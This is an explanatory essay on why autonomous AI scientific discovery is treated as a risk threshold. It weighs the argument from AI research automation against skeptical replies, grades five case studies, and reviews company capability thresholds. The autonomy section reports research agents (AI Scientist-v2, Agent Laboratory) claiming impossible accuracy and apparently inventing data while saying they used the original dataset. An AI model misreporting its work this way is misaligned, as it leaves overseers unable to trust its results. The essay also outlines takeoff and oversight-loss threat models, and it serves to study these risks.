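# Why autonomous scientific discovery is treated as a risk threshold, and the skeptical reply

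## The argument and the reply in outline

Autonomous scientific discovery is when an AI system produces a new, checked and significant finding after doing most of the decisive work itself. Some people who study catastrophic risk from AI treat it as a warning sign, especially when the discovery is open-ended, meaning that people did not fully specify either the question or the measure of success beforehand. They reason that a system that can make discoveries in mathematics or chemistry will soon be able to discover how to build better AI systems, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can supervise. Skeptics reply that programs have made discoveries for years by searching huge numbers of candidates, and that none of those programs became a dangerous general agent.

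### The systems involved

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers feed it an enormous body of writing, the training data, and adjust its internal numbers bit by bit so that its predictions improve. The model acquires grammar and arithmetic without anyone programming them in, because they help with prediction. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the head of the AI company Anthropic gave two examples. To continue "two plus two equals", a model needs the answer. To continue a story in which Chuck takes away an object while Mary isn't looking, it needs some grasp of what Mary still believes.

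A model generalizes when it succeeds on cases that differ from its training data. Repeating a proof from that data is only recall. Proving something that nobody had proved goes beyond recall, though people disagree about how far.

In reinforcement learning, another kind of training, the system tries something, a scoring rule determines whether to reward the attempt, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. This suits tasks with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game. In the same interview, Amodei said the drawback is that somebody has to design the scoring, whereas the text used for prediction already exists. Developers now commonly train systems on prediction first and then use reinforcement learning.

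The field came to that order late. In the written debate *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalled that in 2017 most people expected general ability to come from agents that started with no knowledge and practiced harder and harder tasks in games such as StarCraft and Dota 2. This work produced players that were superhuman, but only at the tasks they had trained on. General-purpose systems came instead from large-scale prediction.

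An AI agent takes a series of actions toward a goal, using the results so far to choose the next one. Developers usually make one by putting a language model inside software that splits a large project into tasks the model can manage. The newsletter Second Thoughts calls this software an agent harness in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). General agency, a much stronger property, is the ability to pursue goals across many kinds of task and obstacle, including ones absent from training. An agent that writes good software may well lack it.

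Discovery by search needs none of this. Suppose someone wants to fit as many equal discs as possible into a square. They write an evaluator, an automatic test that checks for overlaps and counts the discs. A generator proposes arrangements, the evaluator scores them, and the generator varies the best ones and tries again, perhaps millions of times. The program may find an arrangement nobody has seen before, even though it can do nothing else. A narrow search system works this way, on one kind of problem and against a fixed test. The generator may be a language model, which is one reason people disagree about which systems count as narrow search.

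### The argument for alarm

People make the argument in many versions. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. An open-ended discovery cannot be a copy of anything in the training data, so a system that makes one has generalized.
2. The ability behind the discovery is general enough to cover AI research.
3. Once AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems (AI R&D automation), AI progress could speed up so much that years of advances take months or less (rapid takeoff).
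4. Progress that fast would outrun oversight.

Autonomous discovery is therefore a point at which to raise the alarm. A new theorem is harmless in itself, but under this argument it is an indicator, meaning evidence that a dangerous ability is present or near.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, and RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) states it in almost the same words: a model cannot simply pull a novel prediction out of its training data. But the commentary also points out that chaining together a few well-known facts can produce a correct new finding, so a finding can easily be absent from the training data. The argument needs the discovery to be some distance from that data, which the definition alone doesn't guarantee.

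The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a more modest claim than it may seem. The premise is that a system which makes discoveries can also do AI research, or soon will be able to, not that it can do everything. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, defends it by arguing that in both kinds of work, great persistence and a knack for connecting ideas from neighboring fields turn up many results that people had missed.

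Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea in premise 3 to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Today's argument has a much weaker starting point than Good's, because it assumes only a system that has made a discovery. Many people doubt it, and Naam (2026) gives one skeptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

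On oversight (premise 4), the preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* estimates how much research output people would have to supervise and collects evidence that supervising it is hard. Some critics of the wider alarm share part of this concern. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by someone who works at OpenAI, calls the current talk of self-improving AI "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified", but favors laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development.

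A second argument for the same conclusion does not depend on AI research. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, start from the demands of hard science, where success depends on outcomes in the world and requires overcoming many new and varied obstacles. They argue that a system able to do this can be accurately described as acting to achieve goals, that current training methods would give it goals nobody intended, and that catastrophe would follow. If they are right, a capable artificial scientist is dangerous even when AI progress stays slow. However, their summary refers to work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer, which is far beyond a single proof or a single new material.

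### The skeptical reply

The skeptical reply offers counterexamples. Narrow search systems and other specialized programs have made discoveries but plainly lack general ability. A discovery alone therefore doesn't show general ability, so the step from premise 1 to premise 2 fails.

RAND cites the best-known case, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program whose predictions of how proteins fold won its creators a Nobel Prize. It also cites new materials and new mathematical algorithms. The systems behind these results made progress on very hard but well-understood computational problems, sometimes using large amounts of experimental data. One could call them very powerful supercomputers, and nobody expects AlphaFold to start redesigning itself. The same cases also count against the second route, at least in its simplest form, because they show that a program can contribute to science without pursuing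 any goal.

The protein-folding example refutes the claim that discovery always brings general ability. But discovery could still be good evidence of general ability when the system is a general-purpose model not built for that one problem, and an alarm requires only evidence. The example also leaves premises 3 and 4 unaffected, because it doesn't show whether automated AI research would speed up AI progress or whether people could keep up with it.

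A system's narrowness may not be very reassuring. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel grants that OpenAI's GPT-6 is a narrow intelligence that can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But if the narrow skill is AI research, a system without general agency could still help produce one that has it, because better AI research yields models that are better at most things, as happened between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If this is right, the risk argument doesn't need to assume general agency. It still depends on whether the skill behind a given discovery is also the skill that AI research needs, and the example of AlphaFold alone doesn't settle that question.

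### How the question turned round

For two years, the discussion was instead about why models had discovered so little. In the 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorized nearly everything people have written down had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery", a question other people kept returning to. Patel reasoned that a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and see a cure in it. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and attributed this mostly to the models' limited skill, which he expected to improve as they grew. Biology seemed promising to him because discoveries there depend on knowing many facts. He couldn't really say why the models' knowledge had not already made up for their lack of skill.

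The economist Alex Tabarrok posted the question again in February 2025 on the blog Marginal Revolution, under the title *Dwarkesh's Question*. Two years earlier, he had joked that the models had made discoveries but nobody had asked them. In the 2025 post he was less sure, and wrote that, according to Patel, no one had given a good answer.

That same month, AI safety researcher Abram Demski replied on the forum LessWrong to Cole Wyeth, who had written there that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Demski told a secondhand story about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. The chemist got a probable explanation and a suggested change to the setup from a language model, and the change fixed the problem. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it was already on the internet, but a search didn't turn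 it up. Demski asked whether anyone could confirm the story or offer a better one.

The answers were mixed. Someone proposed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs and a search kept the best. It had found a new solution to a known combinatorial problem. An objector replied that the model was only one part of a larger system, and that DeepMind couldn't get more theorems by continuing to run it. Someone else brought up Google's AI "co-scientist", which had offered a research team five hypotheses, one of which matched a result the team had not yet published. But the team had apparently published a related finding and given it to the system. The mathematician Robert Ghrist and two co-authors had credited language models with an interesting conjecture and an elegant proof of it, but the humans had proved it first and had picked the elegant proof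 from among many wrong ones.

None of this is much evidence in either direction. People pass on the one suggestion that worked and forget the others, and a model that offers enough hypotheses to someone who already knows the answer will eventually give the right one. Still, the exchange produced a usable test. Wyeth said a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

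In April 2025 Patel asked the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to explain the absence. He gave the example of a researcher who found a migraine treatment by noticing that magnesium deficiency resembles what happens in the brain during a migraine. Alexander thought that people are also bad at noticing such connections. Hardly anyone realizes that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share a root until they read it in a dictionary, because there are too many pairs of words to compare. Kokotajlo suspected that nobody had seriously tried, since developers had neither built software to make the models hunt for connections nor trained them to do it. Patel concluded, anticipating the later argument, that if the models fail to use their enormous memory because they lack general intelligence, the gains should be enormous once they have it.

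The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025), in *LLM Daydreaming*, blamed the models' inability to learn from experience after training and to keep thinking when nobody is prompting them. Gwern proposed a loop that picks two concepts at random, has one model look for a link between them, has another judge the link, and puts the good ones back into memory for the next round. Most of the loop's effort would be wasted, and it would cost perhaps 20 times as much as normal use. This is again generate-and-test search, but with a model's judgment in place of the fixed test, so a discovery made this way would be hard to classify under the skeptic's distinction.

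RAND's commentary of June 2025 forecast several more years of a "messy middle ground", in which experts would not agree on whether a model had discovered anything. In mathematics, that forecast held for little more than a year. OpenAI published its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, on September 8, 2026, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Patel reports that the solution took 88 hours and came with hundreds of other results. Under Wyeth's test, there is no doubt about a case like that.

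It is much less clear what this shows about general ability, and Patel has misjudged that before. Three years ago he asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and in *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 conversation, Patel concedes that he was right. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who has a similar reservation about the new proofs. Ord sees very little evidence so far that these systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do so. Ord and Patel can both be right, because mathematicians had posed the Navier–Stokes problem, and settled what would count as an answer, long before any language model existed. Its solution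 is therefore a discovery, but not the open-ended kind that premise 1 is about.

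## What counts as an autonomous scientific discovery

Most claims of AI discovery are harder to classify than the Navier–Stokes proof. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Within days, a scientist in Copenhagen objected that the finding matched his team's work, which they had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). To judge such a claim, it helps to ask separately whether anyone made a discovery and how much of the work the AI system did.

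### Discovery

A finding must be new, significant and checked to count as a discovery. It must be new to the world, not only to the system.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, which are among the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The website that tracks them listed the ten as open, but Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs it, explained that this only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had solved them, and Weil deleted the post. The literature search was useful, but it wasn't a discovery. Models have since solved Erdős problems themselves. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that Erdős problems that went unsolved for decades are now being solved at a rate of several a month.

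For the argument about risk, the main reason to require that a discovery be new to the world is that the model can't have copied it. A student who works out a theorem alone, unaware that somebody proved it in 1950, has shown as much ability as the first person did. The same would be true of a language model, but outsiders can't tell whether the earlier proof was in its training data, which covers a large share of everything people have published and which developers rarely disclose.

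Partial copying is harder to catch. Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?* describes how Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher, learned that a manuscript by an AI system had used methods from one of his papers without credit. The manuscript proposed a new design for image-generating models and didn't copy the paper directly. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) list several ways to measure novelty, such as the distance between a new item and everything known, or the absence of any recorded link between two concepts. They think these measures capture only a small part of novelty, and a borrowed method described in new words could probably score well on most of them.

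Significance is even less exact. Researchers judge which results are interesting partly by beauty and fashion, as RAND's commentary points out. Krenn's group asked more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate AI-written research ideas. The group now has over 4,000 rated ideas but still can't explain what makes one interesting.

Two measures of surprise from computer science help a little. Surprisal is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the current model gives to an observation x, so unlikely observations score high. Bayesian surprise measures how much x changes beliefs. It is the sum, over competing hypotheses h, of p(h|x) · log[p(h|x) / p(h)], where p(h) is the belief in h before seeing x and p(h|x) is the belief afterwards. A page of random digits has enormous surprisal, because any particular page is very unlikely, but its Bayesian surprise is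 zero if it changes no beliefs. A significant finding has to change what people believe. Even so, Bayesian surprise depends on which hypotheses somebody thought to include, and Krenn and Champion say that neither measure captures the surprise that philosophers and psychologists describe.

Significance can also take decades to appear. In 1987, biologists first described the odd DNA repeats now known as CRISPR, but they did not turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012.

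Finally, something other than the system itself has to check the result. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a test by Carnegie Mellon University's Nihar Shah and colleagues. They added noise to a dataset, which made near-perfect accuracy impossible. The AI Scientist-v2, a research system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, still reported accuracy of 95 and sometimes 100 percent. It and another system, Agent Laboratory, also seem to have sometimes invented data, then stated in the final report that they had used the original dataset.

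More findings of this sort would make matters worse. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that a flood of AI-generated hypotheses could hold science back unless people find reliable ways to verify them at the same scale. Confirming a hypothesis can take far more work than proposing it. A Slashdot commenter gives the example of the Higgs boson, which Peter Higgs proposed in 1964 and which took 50 years, billions of dollars and thousands of people to confirm.

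### Autonomy

Research has six stages: choosing the question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, judging the result, and recognizing its significance. A discovery is autonomous if an AI system carried out most of the stages that decided the outcome.

Running for a long time without supervision is different from autonomous discovery, and much easier to arrange. The physics blog 4gravitons describes the method in *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025). A second program prompts the model for an action, carries it out, returns the result to the model, and repeats. A long run also doesn't mean that the model made many of the decisions. Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicist Andy Strominger gave an OpenAI model a problem that had stumped him and his collaborators. It concerned gluon amplitudes, which describe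 how the particles that bind quarks together scatter. The model solved it after 12 hours, and the group calls this the first significant AI-driven discovery in theoretical physics. The model got through the stage where the physicists were stuck, but they had chosen the problem and turned the answer into a paper.

A system can also make many of its own decisions and still be narrow. National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024) reports that one workshop speaker named Adam–Eve as the first closed-loop robotic laboratory, one that used the results of each round of experiments to plan the next. Adam could do only one task, which was to investigate which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. It formed hypotheses, designed experiments, ran them with robotic equipment and interpreted the results, all in the 2000s and without a language model.

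### Open-endedness

Adam's builders gave it both its questions and its measure of success, so its discoveries were not open-ended.

AI systems often have considerable autonomy on tasks that are not open-ended. For example, Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested the designs, and some of the strongest bound several times more tightly than the best published result. The task was not open-ended because the goal was clear from the start and a laboratory can measure how tightly a protein binds.

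Even taste can be turned into a fixed target. Krenn and Champion describe Chef Watson, an IBM program that invented recipes by maximizing a combined score for novelty and pleasantness. Its developers measured novelty by Bayesian surprise, comparing each dish with a large collection of existing recipes, and estimated pleasantness from flavor chemistry and human ratings. Chefs judged many of the dishes both new and good. The dishes look like free invention even though the program was searching for recipes that scored well, so we have to examine the setup as well as the product to tell whether a discovery was open-ended.

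People may also do the open-ended part themselves, such as noticing what else a solution is good for. Krenn's group built Theseus, an algorithm that represents quantum-optics experiments as simple graphs. Theseus solved a problem about producing entanglement, a kind of link between particles. The researchers could see from the graph why the solution worked, and they extended the idea to more complex kinds of entanglement.

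Completely open-ended research may not exist. The 4gravitons post describes a hypothetical "physics AI". Its users tell it only to do "good physics", and it comes up with hypotheses they had never considered. Someone could still insist that it was solving a problem people had set, but by that standard many doctoral students aren't doing open-ended research either.

### Five hard cases

Google's Co-Scientist, which came up in the replies to Demski, is a set of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses. In that story, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had asked it how certain pieces of DNA, which can spread resistance genes, get into so many species of bacteria. Their unpublished answer was that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. The system ranked that explanation first within two days.

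How impressive this is depends on what the system could read. The team had already published a related finding in 2023, that this DNA uses viral tails to spread, so the only missing step was that the tails come from viruses of different species. Co-Scientist did more than retrieve, because it supplied that step as a hypothesis, but people had already made and checked the discovery.

Robin, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, carried out more of the stages. People assigned it a disease to work on, dry macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two agents, Crow and Falcon, searched the literature, and a third, Finch, analyzed laboratory data and proposed follow-up experiments. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed using ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, to do this. People ran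 the experiments, and the drug had the predicted effect on cells in a dish, but no one has shown that it helps patients with the disease. In a commentary published alongside the *Nature* paper in May 2026, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine wrote of a discovery cycle "with AI involved in every step", which is accurate if it means that AI contributed to each step without necessarily directing it.

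Sakana AI went further and claimed to have automated the whole research process. The online course The Bullshit Machines skeptically summarizes the claim as saying that machines could generate ideas, run experiments, write the paper and even review it without human supervision. This was feasible because the research was about machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program. In 2025 the company submitted three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and the reviewers accepted one. The accepted paper reported that a technique for improving neural networks had not worked. Sakana's staff had set the broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger batch, and they withdrew the accepted one before publication, as they had agreed with the organizers. Workshops have a lower bar than the main conference, and given the invented data that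 Shah's team later found, acceptance at a workshop is weak evidence that a result is correct.

The Anthropic case from September 2026 is the hardest to grade. The company's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that the agents identified more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected about 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20.

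*Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the agents had instructions to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzyme, with no mention of repeats. But when one agent sent another to inspect DNA near an unusual group of these enzymes, the second agent read the raw sequence and noticed a motif that repeated at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the spacing, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for human review.

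Claude noticed something that nobody had told it to look for, which is a good reason to call the work partly open-ended. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software for searching sequence databases sorts sequences by features that people chose beforehand, so it misses sequences that are odd in other ways.

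People did all the laboratory work. They confirmed that cells copy the repeats into a set of short RNAs, but they don't yet know what the system does and haven't shown that the enzyme is active.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research in Copenhagen, objected that the finding is essentially the same as his. He says he had put drafts of his dissertation and other unpublished material into his private Claude account. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He suggests that either the model somehow trained on information about it or, as he thinks more plausible, the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

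Mestre's two explanations would undermine different parts of the claim. If Claude had learned of his work, the finding would be little evidence that it can go beyond its training data. If people steered the search, Claude might still have noticed the result itself, but it would have worked less autonomously. The two groups may also have found the same thing independently, as often happens in science. In that case Mestre may deserve priority, but Claude's result would be equally good evidence of its ability.

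| | Co-Scientist | GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | Robin | AI Scientist-v2 | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the question | People | People | People named the disease | System, within a topic people set | People named the enzyme family |
| Formed the hypothesis | System, after people | Earlier mathematicians | System | System | System |
| Designed the test | People | Earlier mathematicians | Mostly system | System | System for the data search, people for the laboratory |
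| Ran it | People | Earlier mathematicians | People | System | System for the data search, people for the laboratory |
| Judged the result | People | Earlier mathematicians | System, then people | System, then reviewers | System, then people |
| Saw that it mattered | People | People | System and people | People picked the papers | System flagged it, people pursued it |
| New to the world? | Only the last step | No | Yes, as a proposed use of a known drug | Probably | In dispute |
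| Significant? | Yes | Varies | Possibly | Slightly | Unknown |
| Checked? | Yes, in people's earlier experiments | Yes, long before | In cells | Weakly | The repeats, but not their function |
| Open-ended? | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

### Who gets the credit

Mestre's complaint concerns priority, but some critics doubt that an AI system can earn credit for a discovery at all. MIT Technology Review Japan's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) observes that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. The critics find this at odds with how science works, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute similarly argues in Undark that a predictive model captures only a small part of scientific practice, which also includes institutions, methods,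 history and unequal power over whose questions science answers.

The Claude result gives this view some support. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. He wrote separately that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but it also describes the laboratory's aim as having agents and people collaborate at every step.

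Still, human discoverers depend on other people too. A doctoral student gets credit for spotting a strange repeat even though the supervisor suggested the enzyme and thousands of strangers filled the database. The comparison with a microscope also fails, because a microscope doesn't choose where to point. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real shift because Claude received a broad direction and then had to judge for itself what was interesting. Sudre adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, and in this case that work has barely begun.

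Other objectors argue that a discoverer needs competence, awareness of its own thinking, or a general understanding of the subject, and that AI systems can't be discoverers because they lack these. Duede and Friedman call this position Cognitivism in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* and reject it. They argue that discovery depends on successfully crossing a gap in knowledge, which need not involve those mental capacities.

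RAND's commentary instead emphasizes whether the audience understands the discovery. Its most convincing case would be a new concept, like Darwin's natural selection, that people understand once it is explained and can then build on. Much machine-made science doesn't meet this standard, at least at first. For example, Krenn's programs have designed physics experiments that no human had managed to find, but the researchers usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked.

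RAND also predicted that it would be hard to work out afterwards how much of an idea had come from the model, as Mestre's complaint illustrates. It expected long disagreement among experts, a forecast that was soon out of date in mathematics but fits biology in the autumn of 2026 rather well. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the Claude finding "genuinely intriguing", while other experts called it early and incremental. One biologist wrote, in a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. These people mostly agree about what Claude found but disagree about how important it is.

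### The grade the risk argument needs

The argument for alarm depends on which stages of the research would have failed without people, not on who deserves credit for the discovery. If AI systems could carry out AI research without understanding it in the Cognitivist's sense, AI would still advance at the pace of those systems.

Whether the agent runs the test itself matters least. People did the laboratory work for Robin and for the Claude agents, which is a serious limit on automated biology, but most experiments in AI research run on computers, where an agent can start them itself. The agent also doesn't need to choose the overall question, since a company can tell it to make training cheaper. Each finding can be modest, because many small improvements can add up.

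The argument requires a system that forms hypotheses, designs tests and judges results well enough that its findings pass an independent check. It must do this repeatedly, because people may have picked a single success from many failures. The work must also be more open-ended than a narrow search against a fixed score, or the skeptic can credit the discovery to the evaluator. And the findings must be new, so that they can't have come from the training data.

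The second argument for alarm is that hard science itself requires a system that pursues goals. This argument requires a stricter standard for autonomous discovery, under which the system would have to keep choosing its own next questions and get past obstacles that nobody foresaw.

None of the five cases reaches even the lower of these grades. Robin and the Claude agents produced better science than the AI Scientist-v2, but people kept control of important stages of their research. The AI Scientist-v2 handled nearly every stage of research in machine learning, the field that matters most to the argument, but its reports were too unreliable to count as discoveries without someone else checking them.

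## What a risk threshold is, and what AI companies' thresholds say

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or regulator says a system needs stronger safeguards. Companies write most of these thresholds for themselves. One detailed example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary and has revised eight times since 2023. It covers catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

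Anyone who treats a scientific discovery as a reason for alarm is proposing another threshold that would differ from most existing ones.

### Harmful abilities and indicators

Some abilities are dangerous because of what people can do with them directly. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Once a model has this ability, anyone with access and bad intentions can use it. The safeguards to prevent this include filters on what the model will answer and security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

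A possible indicator, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, is harmless in itself and matters for risk only because of what else the system that wrote it can probably do.

A company that finds a harmful ability needs safeguards against the harm, but if it sees only an indicator, it should first look for the ability behind it. Anthropic now treats one of its own thresholds more like an indicator. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. It said it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

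AI R&D automation is harder to classify. In the argument for alarm, it is a cause of danger, though not a weapon, because faster AI progress would bring every other dangerous ability sooner. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it added a threshold for AI research in 2024. It also said the ability might be "an early warning sign" that models could automate research in other fields, which makes it an indicator as well.

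A scientific discovery is usually a less direct sign of danger. It may be evidence that a system can automate AI research, which could then bring directly harmful abilities sooner. Each step is uncertain, so a discovery should cause less alarm than the harmful abilities themselves.

Some discoveries are hazardous, however. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A new and important flaw found this way could count as an autonomous discovery. OpenAI is concerned about what an attacker could do with such a flaw, and Astra's mathematical proofs don't raise that concern.

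Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is similar. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to. The model would need real scientific ability, but the threshold covers only work on weapons that could kill about as many people as COVID-19, or more.

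### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The threshold closest to the argument for alarm is Anthropic's "automated R&D in key domains". Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, defines it as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

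For now, the company tests only for the ability to do AI research. It expects AI research to suit the current strengths of AI systems, and finds this ability easier to assess than ability in other fields. It also argues that automated AI research alone could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats in the policy would develop very quickly.

These are sensible reasons for starting with AI research, but Anthropic's tests for automated research wouldn't detect a model that transformed weapons research but was of little use to AI researchers, even though it would meet the written definition. Discoveries in physics or materials science might be useful evidence of such a model, whatever they reveal about AI research.

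Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider it met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the usual rate. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
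- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or more computing power wouldn't count.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor, because growth compounds. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, a company makes two normal years of progress in one, so effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

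If computing power still grows only threefold in that year, algorithmic progress must provide the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, and 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, so algorithmic progress has to run at three times its normal speed.

The researchers need an even larger boost. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times. If computing power gets no extra boost, that requires four to nine times the labor at the start, and more later as the easy ideas run out.

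In the same model, if AI doubles researchers' output, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, overall progress then speeds up by only about 20 percent. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had doubled its researchers' productivity and still be far from this threshold.

The February 2026 version of the policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers were unsure which kind of doubling this meant. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

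In July, Anthropic also considered a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its normal speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at normal speed. The tools have doubled the pace of progress, yet nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. In the same note, it admitted that the threshold, which it intends to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

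That choice makes sense if the danger is runaway speed. It fits the worry about oversight less well, because people could lose track of research that AI systems were doing at an ordinary pace.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic had struggled to apply an earlier version of this threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

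METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and where Cotra works, reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

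By the autumn, the question was whether such a speedup had already arrived. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, the company wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. These statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects.

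Allowing this makes sense because a benchmark score reflects research finished months ago. A company that waits for its scores to rise faster will therefore learn of an acceleration late. Anthropic disclosed on November 2 that this had happened to it before.

But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, and wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. The public knows that Anthropic considers the threshold met but can't see much of the reasoning.

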